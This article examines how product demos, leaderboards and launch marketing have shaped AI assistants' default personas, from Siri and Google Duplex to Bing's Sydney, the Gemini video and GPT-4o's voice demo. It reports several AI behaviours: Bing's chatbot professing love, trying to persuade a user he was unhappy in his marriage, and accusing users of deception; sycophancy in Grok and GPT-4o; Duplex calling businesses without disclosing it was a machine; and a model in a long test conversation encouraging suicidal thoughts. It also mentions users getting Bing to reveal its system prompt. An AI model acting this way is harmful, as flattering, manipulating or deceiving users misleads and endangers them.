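# How product demos and launch marketing shape the default persona of AI assistants

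## What a default persona is and how a launch can change it

An AI assistant is software that answers questions and carries out requests in everyday language. Apple's Siri brought assistants to a mass public in 2011, and the best-known ones today include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. Each has a default persona, the character it shows when the user has set no preference. This persona includes its tone, warmth, humour, deference and way of describing itself. Given the same question, one assistant may open with a joke and a compliment while another gives two dry sentences. The companies that make the assistants decide much of the default persona and revise it often.

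Companies tend to launch a new version of an assistant with a stage presentation, a film, a place in a public ranking or a page of sample answers. A two-minute clip conveys charm more easily than accuracy. An assistant's showcase behaviour is how it acts in a demo, an advertisement or a version entered for a ranking. This may differ from how it acted in the version the company tested for safety, and either may differ from how it acts in the version users receive. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts. Some comes from anonymous sources in the press and allegations in lawsuits, which deserve a different degree of trust.

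### Persona, capability, preset and voice

A model's capability is what it can do, such as solve an equation or write working code, and its persona is how it does it. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) compares how differently trained versions of one small model responded when asked where to buy steroids. All of them declined, but the sarcastic version joked about the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, the caring one steered towards healthier approaches, and the poetic one brought up rivers carving stone.

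A persona is more than a tone. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. In the paper's example, a person writes formally at work and casually to friends while keeping a single persona. An assistant can likewise joke about films and be serious about a diagnosis. A change in manner becomes a problem when it changes the substance of an answer. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users more than the facts or their interests warrant, can look like friendliness in a short exchange, but it changes what the assistant tells them.

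Users can replace the default persona with a preset, but anyone who never opens the menu gets the default. By November 2025 ChatGPT had presets including "Cynic", "Robot", "Listener" and "Nerd", and an update that month added "Friendly", "Candid" and several more, according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo explained that "one default clearly can't meet everyone's needs."

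A synthetic voice is the sound of software speaking its answers. ChatGPT users choose one under a Voice setting, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, and adjust tone and warmth in a different menu. Listeners probably do not separate voice from warmth so clearly, since much of what people hear as warmth comes from intonation.

### Where the character comes from

A language model starts as a base model, which learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text and can continue a passage in the voice of almost any character. Post-training then teaches the model to behave as an assistant, first with example answers and then with rewards.

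The assistant character is partly formed before post-training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and recorded their internal activity. The roles differed most in how closely they resembled the model's ordinary assistant character. Reviewers and consultants were close to it, while bards and ghosts were far from it. In the one model whose base version they could examine, almost the same pattern was present before post-training. Fiction can also influence the assistant's behavior. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories in which different types of character mentioned bees or crows when told not to do something. The assistant picked up the habit most strongly from the characters most like itself. Still, companies do most of their deliberate shaping in post-training, which begins with examples.

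OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training the base model on "ideal responses" written by people or existing models. If many of those responses open by praising the question, the model will tend to do so too.

**Reward signals.** Next the model writes several answers to a prompt. A reward signal scores each answer, and training makes the kinds of answer that score highly more likely. OpenAI combines many such signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written guidance, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that xAI used other AI models as graders to optimise style and personality, which have no answer key. Rewards can also restrain a persona. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes lowering the reward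 for undesirable behaviour and lists sycophancy among the harmful tendencies the company assesses.

Rewarding a model for one optional persona can also change how it writes without that persona. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an increase in goblin and gremlin metaphors to a reward meant for one preset, "Nerdy". That preset produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. During training, creature words also rose by nearly the same relative proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI then used some of the rewarded answers as examples in later training, which strengthened the habit. It retired the preset in March 2026, too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had already begun.

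OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls defaults the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. Some defaults are easy to override. In the *Model Spec* (2025), for example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. The defaults of truthfulness and objectivity are harder to change and need an explicit instruction. The Spec is a target, usually set up to three months ahead of the product, and OpenAI says that training can lag behind it or teach something inconsistent with it. It also covers only the model, not product features such as memory. The Spec is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI intended but weak evidence of how the assistant behaved for a user on a given day.

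**The system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that the company places before every conversation and can change without retraining. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that a "Personality System Prompt Update" on 22 January 2026 made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Because such changes are quick, the system prompt is useful for adjusting a persona just before a launch or after a complaint.

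For spoken assistants, the last layer of the persona is vocal delivery. A June 2025 entry in the *Model Release Notes* describes an upgrade to ChatGPT's voice mode with subtler intonation, realistic pauses and better expression of empathy and sarcasm. The same words can sound patient or flirtatious depending on delivery, and a written transcript will not show the difference.

### How far a short description can move a model

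Companies publish little detail about their character training, so the clearest public demonstration of it comes from Maiya and colleagues. They wrote roughly ten first-person sentences for each of 11 personas, including humorous, sycophantic, loving and malevolent ones. One sentence for the humorous persona states that the assistant is not afraid to tease gently.

The researchers then used each description to train a small model in two stages. First, a larger "teacher" model was given the description and answered a set of prompts in character, while the small model answered the same prompts without it. Training pushed the small model towards the teacher's answers and away from its own. Second, the partly trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself, and the researchers trained it further on that text. They did this with Llama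 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, all small models that anyone can download.

Language models are unreliable when they describe their own personalities, so the researchers measured which traits the models chose. They offered a model two traits from a list of about 150, told it to adopt one without saying which, and had a second model guess the choice from the answer. From 25,000 such answers, they scored each trait with Elo, the method chess uses to rate players from wins and losses. Before training, the trait rankings of three models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.44, where 1 would mean identical order. After training on the loving description, the correlation rose to 0.87.

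When the researchers told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves, personas that came only from a system prompt often reverted to the generic helpful assistant, but the trained ones mostly persisted. A company that wants a lasting character therefore has reason to train it in, though it will then take longer to remove.

Maiya and colleagues report little effect on general ability except with the malevolent persona, but with the loving persona, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 54.7 to 47.4. Its score on a test of common-sense reasoning rose by about ten points. The other two models showed no comparable fall in truthfulness. The study was also more limited than a commercial launch, since every model had fewer than 10 billion parameters, no human raters took part, and the same AI model served as teacher and judge.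 It shows that a page of description, expanded into thousands of training examples, can measurably change a default persona, but not how any particular company's persona came about.

### What the checks before release can detect

OpenAI's 2025 account of sycophancy lists several kinds of check, ending with trials on real users. Each kind covers a different aspect of behaviour.

An offline evaluation tests a model on a fixed set of prompts before any user sees it. It is easy to repeat and good for comparing versions. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe one with 596 prompts that covers personality and tone, among other things. GPT-4o complied with the Spec 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. They call the evaluation a "low-resolution view", made of short and simple scenarios. A fixed set can only catch faults that somebody thought to write a prompt for, and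 short prompts miss problems that develop over a long conversation. Lu and colleagues ran one long conversation between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in distress, in which the model drifted from its assistant character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

Expert conversations fill part of that gap. In what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks," experienced staff talk with a model before release to judge how it behaves. They can notice that a model feels ingratiating even when no score has changed. But a few people cannot cover the ways hundreds of millions of people use it, and their sense that something is off is easy to overrule when the scores look good.

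In the spring of 2025, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though the company also tested answers on suicide and health. For big launches, it published the results alongside the model in a document called a system card. A model that refuses every request for a weapon can still flatter a user into quitting a job. Safety tests have since come to cover more of a model's persona.

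The A/B test comes last. Some users get the new version, and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. This shows what people like in ordinary use, at a scale no panel of experts can match, but not whether it is good for them. For example, in blind comparisons on live traffic, xAI found that users preferred Grok 4.1 to the previous version 64.78% of the time. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reported that the model's sycophancy rate in xAI's own safety tests was 0.19 or 0.23, depending on the mode, compared with 0.07 for Grok 4. The two comparisons may not have used the same builds, so they do not prove that users were rewarding flattery, but they show that a model can get an excellent preference score while sycophancy rises.

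A newer method draws on both ends of this sequence. *Deployment Simulation* describes how OpenAI researchers take recent real conversations, remove the old model's reply and have the candidate model write a new one. The prompts are therefore ordinary, whereas *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* notes that the industry's usual tests favour difficult or adversarial cases. In trials with GPT-5 models, the method predicted the direction of error trends 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. The method seems inherently limited because the users in those conversations were replying to the old persona, and a warmer or colder one might have led them to say something different.

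If all of this fails, a company can still roll back the release, which means withdrawing it and restoring an earlier version. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with a GPT-4o update that had passed the company's checks.

### What the public sees, and who picked it

A company has the most control in an edited video. It chooses the prompts, records as many attempts as it likes, keeps the best answer and can cut the pauses. In a live demo, the company still chooses the questions, the presenter and the settings, and can rehearse until it knows roughly what will happen, but it can't edit out a bad answer given on stage.

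A preference leaderboard is a public ranking of models based on people's votes between two anonymous answers. Voters write the questions, so a company cannot pick flattering ones. But it can choose which version of its model to enter, and it can enter one tuned for voters and ship a different one. Grok 4.1 competed on LMArena, the best-known leaderboard of this kind, under the code names "quasarflux" and "tensor", and took first and second place.

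A company has the least control over what any one person sees in a staged rollout, because users bring their own problems to the product. The company still decides who gets the new version, how long the trial lasts and which result counts as success. xAI released preliminary builds of Grok 4.1 this way for two weeks in November 2025, without an announcement. The launch page then used hand-picked material. It showed an old and a new reply to a grieving cat owner side by side, and the new one was longer, more intimate and ended in a heart. The page also reported an emotional intelligence score from a test run with no system prompt, which may not be how the assistant runs in the app.

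### Three pressures and a rival explanation

A launch can act on a persona in at least three ways, and they leave different traces.

Design pressure means choosing a persona because it works well in a demo. For example, a company might rehearse a stage demo of a cooking assistant. The room laughs when the assistant teases the presenter about burnt onions, so the team adds teasing to the example answers. After launch, the assistant teases tired parents every weeknight as they cook. The best evidence of this pressure would be a dated design note or a designer's statement linking the trait to the event. A trait's appearance on stage before users have the product is weaker evidence, though it rules out that product's usage data as the source.

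Schedule pressure can affect an assistant's character without anyone intending it, because a company may shorten its tests to meet a launch date. For example, a firm might plan three weeks of long conversations with a new model, then cut them to four days when a rival announces an event. The assistant could then ship with a habit of begging users to stay that appears only after the fortieth message. Showing that schedule pressure was responsible would require the original test plan, a list of the tests completed, and some reason to think the missing tests would have found the fault, since a short test period can simply mean the update was easy.

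Selection pressure is the practice of releasing the version that early users or voters like best. Suppose a team has six candidates, and one happens to compliment every question. It wins the trial by two points, so the team releases it. If this happens over several updates, the product becomes a flatterer even though nobody asked for one. If the losing candidates flattered less and got lower ratings, that is strong evidence that selection caused the flattery. Companies can also apply the same preference twice, by using users' thumbs-up as a reward signal during training and then choosing which version to release based on users' ratings.

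The rival explanation is that personas follow everyday usage data, and launches only reveal what months of feedback have already produced. OpenAI's record gives this a fair amount of support, since it looks more like continual adjustment than preparation for launch events. The company made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within about a year of its launch, most of them without a stage event. The *Model Release Notes* credit user feedback for a change of tone in March 2026, and two weeks later record a cut in teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". They announced more enthusiastic use of emoji in January 2025, but in May 2026 the company was promising fewer gratuitous ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

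These notes are the company's own account, however, and can lack detail. For an August 2024 update, OpenAI said that users tended to prefer the new version but that it could not yet explain exactly how the responses differed. The rival explanation also overlaps with selection pressure, because an A/B test is itself usage data. The difference between them is how long the use lasts. A two-week trial records first impressions, and a persona chosen on first impressions is much like one chosen for a stage demo. If companies were following everyday use over the longer term, their decisions should reflect what people still value after months, and they should reject traits that users like at first but later find irritating.

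Timing alone can't show whether launch marketing changed a persona. New models usually have new post-training, so a persona can change on launch day just because the model changed. Some traits also serve neither a launch audience nor users. For example, OpenAI didn't plan the goblin references for a keynote. They came from a reward for a preset that accounted for 2.5% of responses.

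## From Siri to the Gemini video: demos of 2011 to 2023

Apple introduced Siri in October 2011 as a feature of the iPhone 4S. At the presentation, an Apple executive asked the assistant who it was, and its reply, "I am a humble personal assistant," got a laugh, according to HuffPost. Siri matched spoken requests to tasks it could perform, such as scheduling a meeting or checking the weather, and answered questions that didn't call for a task with replies people had written in advance, including that one. Apple's staff could in principle read all of these replies before launch, and a user who asked the same question at home would hear one from the same set.

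### What Apple did with the start-up's character

Siri's character predates Apple's product. Siri began in early 2010 as an iPhone app from a start-up of 24 people. Its chief executive, Dag Kittlaus, and a design expert, Harry Saddler, gave it an attitude and a backstory. They wanted it to be "otherworldly," "vaguely aware of popular culture" and drily witty. When a user asked about gyms, Siri replied, "Yeah, your grip feels weak." When asked about HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, it sulkily refused to discuss the subject.

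Adam Cheyer, another founder, explained that the backstory also kept Siri's answers consistent (in Yukari Iwatani Kane's book *Haunted Empire*, quoted by Cult of Mac). The team had to decide whether Siri was a man or a woman, whether it was a human, a machine or an alien, and how it was related to Apple.

Apple bought the company in 2010 and kept the assistant's dry humour, which Steve Jobs liked, but removed the swearing. It also disconnected the assistant from most of the 42 web services that had let the app reserve tables, buy tickets and call taxis, and added a speaking voice and more languages. MacRumors' *How Apple Approached Developing Siri's Personality* (2011) cites two descriptions of Siri's character from The Wall Street Journal. Norman Winarsky, a co-founder who did not move to Apple, recalled "occasionally a light attitude" in the start-up's version. Someone who had worked on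 Siri at Apple described Apple's aim as "friendly and humble", with an edge.

The Journal's anonymous Apple source said Apple also wanted to "forge an emotional tie with customers," partly by using their nicknames, a claim AppleInsider repeats. This is the closest Siri's record comes to evidence that demos put pressure on the design, but it is weak evidence. The source described a tie with people who owned the phone, not with a keynote audience, and Siri's wit had been in a working app for well over a year before Apple demonstrated it on stage.

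Still, by the time of the keynote, Siri had kept its jokes but lost some of its abilities. iPhone users could not reserve a restaurant table through it until 2012. Industry insiders told HuffPost that a company of Apple's size found it harder to strike deals with dozens of outside services. The original app had also shown sample questions with every query, so people knew what to ask, while Apple's version mostly left them to guess. People who knew the early app complained that Apple's slogan, "Your wish is its command," promised too much. In a December 2012 test by the investment bank Piper Jaffray, Siri understood 91% of queries and answered 77% correctly.

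Siri launched with hidden jokes that Apple's executives knew nothing about, according to a New York Times report by Nick Bilton quoted in The Loop (2015). The start-up's engineers had scattered the jokes through hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Apple could have read all of it, but its executives apparently had not. When a user said "I need to hide a body", Siri suggested swamps, dumps and mines. Apple later removed many of these jokes, and Siri then replied to the same request with "I used to know the answer to this…"

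Apple also revised Siri's persona by rewriting individual answers. Internal documents that a contractor leaked to The Guardian describe a project to rewrite what Siri said about feminism and sexual harassment. Siri used to answer users who called it a "slut" with "I'd blush if I could." Apple changed the answer to "I won't respond to that." Under the writing guidelines in the same documents, Siri was to be playful, humble and genderless, and "in nearly all cases" to have no point of view. Another rule was that an artificial being should not let a user believe it was human, even by omission. Apple last updated these guidelines in June 2018. A month earlier, Google had played developers two phone calls in which its assistant gave the people who answered no hint that it was a machine.

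### Duplex and the person who answered the phone

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented Duplex at the company's developer conference in May 2018. Duplex was an extension of Google Assistant that phoned businesses on a user's behalf. Pichai played recordings of one call to a hair salon and one to a restaurant instead of having Duplex place a call on stage. The audience cheered the voice, which said "um" as a person does when thinking.

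*Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018) explains that the system added a "hmm" or an "uh" where it joined very different pieces of sound, or where it needed to signal that it was still processing. In Google's user studies, people found conversations with these sounds more familiar and natural. People expect an instant answer to a simple "hello?", so in extreme cases Duplex skipped its main neural network and used a faster, rougher method, usually paired with a more hesitant reply. This cut the delay to less than a tenth of a second. Google trained the network on anonymised phone conversations, and Duplex could handle only a few narrow subjects, such as appointments and holiday opening hours.

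The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demo "horrifying." Montgomery's *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls* reports her objection that Google had not told the person on the line that a bot was calling and had added the "ummm" and "aaah" to deceive them. Fortune (2018) summed up the complaint as "good tech; bad ethics."

Google replied within days that it was designing the feature "with disclosure built-in" and that it had shown an early demo at the conference. It would not say whether the backlash had prompted the promise. The idea was probably not new, since Leviathan and Matias had already called transparency a key part of a good experience in their announcement and promised to experiment with the right approach, but Google had still chosen to play calls without any disclosure.

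Seven weeks after the conference, Google showed reporters how Duplex would now open its calls. *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout* (Nakashima, 2018) gives two versions. In one, Duplex introduced itself as "Google's automated booking service" and said it would record the call. In the other, it was "the Google Assistant, calling to make a reservation for a client," and described the call as automated. When an Associated Press reporter playing a restaurant employee objected to the recording, Duplex offered to call back on an unrecorded line, and a human operator called within minutes to complete the booking.

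Google kept the "um"s in the assistant's speech. Scott Huffman, who ran engineering for Google Assistant, played the reporters an early prototype that had filled an awkward silence with an off-key "Hello." He said that people used to hang up on it and that each step towards natural speech had raised the success rate. If so, the "um"s came from trial calls and not from a wish to impress developers, although all the evidence comes from Google.

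Huffman's defence doesn't fully answer Tufekci. A human-sounding voice might complete more calls because people find it comfortable to talk to, or because they don't realise they are talking to a machine and so don't object. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the same voice with and without the disclosure. Google told reporters that four in five calls were completed without human help, but that figure doesn't show which explanation is right.

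Axios' *What Google isn't telling us about its AI demo* (2018) also raised some doubt about the recordings, because neither business gave its name on picking up or asked for the customer's contact details, and there seemed to be no background noise. Axios phoned more than two dozen salons and restaurants, and every one gave its name immediately. Google would not say whether it had edited the calls or identify the businesses, even after Axios promised confidentiality in writing.

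Mashable identified a restaurant from a photograph of two Duplex engineers eating a meal that the system had booked. The restaurant's manager said that Google had given no warning of the call, according to SiliconANGLE (2018). That makes it less likely that this call was staged, but Google may still have trimmed the two recordings it played on stage.

The version of Duplex that users received was more modest than the demo. According to Scientific American, Google first tested it with a hand-picked group of consumers, in calls that opened with full disclosure. Slashdot's *Google Is Being Vague With Disclosure In Early Real-World Duplex Calls* quotes The Verge on a vaguer opening, from a journalist's demo of the early release in November 2018. The caller said they were "calling from Google" and that the call might be recorded, but never mentioned automation. Google may not have broken its promise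 to disclose automation, because its employees handled some of the calls and this caller could have been one of them.

Google confirmed to The New York Times that by May 2019 about 25% of Duplex calls began with a person in a call centre and another 15% needed one to step in, which left roughly 60% without human help. Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019) adds that people completed three out of four successful bookings in the newspaper's tests. The assistant in the stage demo was fully automated and did not identify itself, whereas the released service identified itself more often and quite often used human callers.

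### ChatGPT's release and Bing's launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview on 30 November 2022, with a blog post and a free web page but no stage event. The post included a few sample conversations and listed the model's faults, including that it was often too wordy and kept repeating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. More than a million people signed up within five days. The polite, even-tempered manner that many people now expect of an AI assistant therefore reached the public with almost no staging, which is a reason not to overstate the influence of launch events.

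On 7 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Microsoft invited the press to its headquarters to see a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot built on a newer OpenAI model. Executives had the chatbot plan a five-day trip to Mexico City, compare vacuum cleaners for pet hair and summarise a clothing company's quarterly results. Each task took a few exchanges, and the chatbot came across as a brisk research aide.

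Microsoft confirmed after the launch that it had begun testing a predecessor, a chatbot codenamed Sydney and based on earlier models, in India in late 2020. In November 2022 someone complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had turned rude and had told them that reporting it was useless. One forum post is weak evidence, and it's unclear whether anyone responsible for the launch had read it. But the complaint closely resembles what the press found in February, so limited testing could reveal the fault.

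People outside Microsoft saw the new Bing's persona soon after they began using it. Newman's *Microsoft Responds to Feedback About Creepy AI* quotes a reply that accused a user of trying to "deceive me, confuse me, and annoy me" and ended, "I have been a good Bing." New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked with the chatbot for about two hours. It told him its name was Sydney, said it loved him and tried to persuade him that he was unhappy in his marriage. According to GeekWire, Roose wrote that the conversation had disturbed him so much that he could not sleep.

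The name Sydney came from Microsoft's system prompt, which users got the chatbot to reveal within days. In the prompt, Microsoft told the model to give answers that were positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging. Microsoft did not tell it to declare love, but it did ask for more than a search tool.

A week after the launch, Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge* that sessions of 15 or more questions could draw out replies that were repetitive, unhelpful or out of keeping with "our designed tone." It suggested two causes. A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected users' tone. Microsoft also said that people were using chat for "social entertainment," a use it had not fully envisioned.

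The same post reported that users had given 71% of the AI-written answers a thumbs-up. Both findings can be true, because a small number of long conversations that go badly wrong barely affect a rating averaged over many short searches.

Microsoft told Fortune (2023) that it had updated the service several times in response to feedback. Then, on 17 February, it limited each conversation to five turns (a turn is one question and one answer) and each user to 50 turns a day. It said most people found what they wanted within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Within days Microsoft raised the limit to six turns and said it intended to go higher. It also let users choose between "Precise," "Balanced" and "Creative" replies, which gave them some control over the tone. By June the limit was 30 turns.

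The cap worked at once, whereas retraining would have taken longer. But it did not give the model a steadier character, and it cut off people whose long conversations were going well. By Microsoft's own account, the company had expected people to use a search tool and was not prepared for long conversations. Schedule pressure is a natural suspicion given the speed of the launch, but the public record does not include Microsoft's test plan or any test it dropped.

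### Why a short demo could not reveal Sydney

Before every answer, the software gives the model the system prompt followed by the conversation so far, and the model continues that text. At the first turn, the text is almost entirely the company's instructions and one question. By the twentieth, it also contains 19 of the model's replies, which act as examples of how the character talks. If the last few sounded hurt or defensive, the next is likely to sound that way too. The user's tone affects the reply in the same way, which fits the second cause Microsoft gave.

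More short tests would not have helped. Suppose a company runs 1,000 test conversations of three turns each. The 3,000 answers are plenty to catch a fault that affects one answer in 500, but they can't reveal a fault that begins only at the fifteenth turn. If the company instead runs 100 conversations of 30 turns, it collects the same number of answers, and 1,600 of them come at the fifteenth turn or later.

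The length of the conversations probably didn't cause the chatbot's odd behavior by itself. Roose had pressed it about its hidden desires, and other users had argued with it or accused it of lying. A presenter selling a new product asks friendly questions about holidays and vacuum cleaners, so even an hour-long demo might have gone smoothly.

Factual mistakes are easier to catch because a single answer can contain one. On 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft's event, Google published an advertisement for its chatbot, Bard. In it, Bard said the James Webb Space Telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but astronomers had taken them in 2004 with another telescope. After the press reported the error, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The software engineer Dmitri Brereton then went through Microsoft's demo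 and found wrong figures in the financial summary. Anyone with the recordings and a reliable source could find both errors.

### The Gemini video and the prompts behind it

In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini models with an edited video, *Hands-on with Gemini*. A pair of hands draws, plays games and does tricks on a table while a person talks to the assistant, which answers aloud almost instantly. The assistant follows a drawing from the first squiggle to a finished duck, and exclaims "What the quack!" when it is shown a blue toy duck. TechCrunch reported that the video got a million views in about a day.

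The Gemini video appeared to show the model responding to film and spoken questions, but Google had used still frames from the footage and written prompts. Bloomberg first reported the discrepancy, and Google confirmed it, according to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*. Google had published many of the prompts on launch day in a developer guide, *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), and they differ considerably from what viewers saw.

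| Scene | What the video appeared to show | What Google gave the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hand gestures | Gemini recognises rock, paper, scissors from silent movements | An image with all three gestures together, a question and the hint "it's a game" |
| Planets | The person asks only whether three drawings are in the correct order | The question, plus an instruction to consider distance from the sun and explain the reasoning |
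| Cups and ball | Gemini tracks a ball as the cups move | The rules, two worked examples of a swap, then still images |
| Map | Gemini invents a guessing game | The rules of the game and an example round with a wrong and a right guess |
| Rubber duck | Gemini works out the material when the person squeezes the toy | A still image, then a written note that the duck squeaks |

The abilities shown in the film were real but less reliable than it suggested. Gemini recognised the gestures as a game once it had the hint, and it generalised from two example swaps to a third it had not seen. Chen concedes that Gemini did not always win the cup game and that swapping two empty cups could cause it to make mistakes.

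Gemini's character also differed. In the video it says, "I know what you're doing! You're playing Rock, Paper, Scissors!", while in Chen's guide it replies, "You're playing rock, paper, scissors." Most of the guide's other short answers are just as flat, such as "The coin is gone."

This does not prove that anyone at Google rewrote the lines, since the livelier ones may have come from other attempts or from prompts that asked for a playful tone. But Google admitted shortening the answers and reducing the delays, and those edits can make an assistant that pauses and then explains at length seem quick-witted. The replies in Chen's guide are text, so Google probably added the voice's warmth when it made the film.

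Viewers could not easily check the Gemini video against a product either. TechCrunch could not tell which Gemini model it showed. Bard was running the smaller Gemini Pro at the time, and Google was not releasing the larger Gemini Ultra until the following year.

Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president in charge of Google Assistant and Bard, publicly defended the film at a conference that month, calling it "completely real" (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). She said that the prompts and responses were real and that Google had shortened parts and disclosed doing so. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, made the same point in The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023). He added that the film illustrated what experiences built with Gemini "could look like" and was meant to inspire developers. He also showed a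 version of the planets test that worked without the hint about the sun, although its instructions described Gemini as an expert on planets.

Google had disclosed a good deal. The film opened with a notice that Google had shortened sequences, and the description linked to Chen's guide. But viewers had to click "more" to see the link and the fuller notice, and they could not learn from the word "shortened" that the assistant never heard a voice. Vinyals's phrase "could look like" describes the film more accurately than Hsiao's "completely real."

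The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the American advertising industry, then looked into whether the film accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video, and how fast. During the inquiry, Google agreed to unlist the standalone film and show it only alongside the guide. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, the division was not concerned that the two together would mislead people, and it closed the case without further analysis. It therefore neither found that Google had misled anyone nor cleared the film as most people had first seen it. The inquiry did not cover Gemini's tone. OpenAI presented a new voice assistant live five months later.

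### From written lines to trained behaviour

Each of these assistants had to be fixed in a different way. When Apple disliked a Siri joke, someone could find the line and replace it. A trained network generated Duplex's side of the conversation, but Google could still add a fixed sentence at the start of a call and have it ready for reporters in seven weeks. Nobody at Microsoft had written "I have been a good Bing," so the company had to change the conditions that produced it, and it could change the length of the conversation fastest.

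Scripts had a serious weakness because writers cannot anticipate every question. Before Apple's rewrite, a user who asked whether Siri was a feminist might get "Sorry, I don't really know." A trained assistant can answer an unexpected question in character, but the same flexibility let Bing's chatbot argue with users and profess love.

Training also changed what viewers can learn from a demo. The humble reply at Apple's keynote was stored text that shipped with the product. A trained model's answer on stage is one of many it might have given, and the next user may get a different one because the prompt, settings or earlier conversation has changed. To show that the demo persona matches the one that ships, a company would need a large sample of answers from both, under the same settings and in conversations as long as those users have. Google's guide gave viewers a few dozen hand-picked prompts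 and answers, more than Apple, Google or Microsoft had offered with the earlier demos.

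## The GPT-4o voice demo of May 2024

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, in a livestream on 13 May 2024. Researchers on stage spoke to it and interrupted it, and it answered almost at once in a warm female voice that laughed readily. After coaching one of them through an algebra problem, it added, "Wow, that's quite the outfit you've got on." *OpenAI debuts a speedier model for powering ChatGPT and more free features* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) described the voice as flirtatious-sounding and reported that the remark surprised the audience.

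Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the demo by posting one word, "her". *Her* is a 2013 film in which a man falls in love with a virtual assistant voiced by Scarlett Johansson. Fortune (2024) noted that Altman had named it his favourite science fiction film the previous September. The day after the demo, Google held its developer conference and showed a talking assistant called Project Astra.

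In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the voice had grown so flirtatious during the livestream that OpenAI cut the sound. They had interviewed more than 40 current and former employees but did not give a source for this detail. Metz and Ghaffary, writing on the day of the demo, listed audio that "frequently cut out" among its snags. Interconnects' *OpenAI chases Her*, a commentary by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the remark about the outfit as breaking off at "Love the…". The break could have been a deliberate cut, a technical fault or a presenter talking over the model. If the Times is right, somebody at OpenAI decided during the broadcast that the persona had gone too far.

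### How ChatGPT learned to laugh

ChatGPT had been able to talk since September 2023, but it used three programs in sequence. The first turned the user's speech into text, the second, a language model, wrote a reply, and the third read the reply aloud. This was slow, and it limited the persona. The language model received only text, so it could not detect whether the user sounded upset, and the third program received only the words of the reply.

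GPT-4o processed and produced audio directly, so post-training could encourage or discourage sighs and giggles like any other part of an answer. Lambert argued that the new model could have expressed almost any character and that OpenAI had chosen one "extremely close" to the assistant in *Her*. He also found "slightly off-putting personalities" in other demo videos on OpenAI's YouTube channel, which suggests that the compliment in the live demo was not an isolated oddity.

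OpenAI had already considered how ChatGPT should respond to romantic advances in text. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, developed the assistant's personality with a film director long before the company auditioned any voices, according to *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, a Washington Post investigation reprinted in The Spokesman-Review. If a user asked, "Will you be my girlfriend?", Jang wanted ChatGPT to set a clear boundary but let the person down gently. The director helped write a reply that included the words "consider me a cheerleader not a participant."

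The script did not determine how ChatGPT would sound, though, and a remark about someone's clothes probably would not break a rule about romance anyway.

### The dispute over Sky

Most of the GPT-4o demos used Sky, one of ChatGPT's five voices. Spyglass observed that Sky had been available since ChatGPT's voice feature launched, but hardly anyone seemed to notice it until the week of the demos. People then began to say it sounded like Scarlett Johansson.

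*Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel* (Gerut, 2024) reports Johansson's statement of 20 May. She said Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT, telling her that she could help consumers feel comfortable with AI and that people might find her voice comforting. She declined. When she heard the demo, she was shocked that Altman "would pursue a voice that sounded so eerily similar to mine," and she took his "her" post as a hint that the likeness was deliberate. Her lawyers sent two letters asking exactly how OpenAI had made Sky, and she said the company then "reluctantly agreed" to take the voice down.

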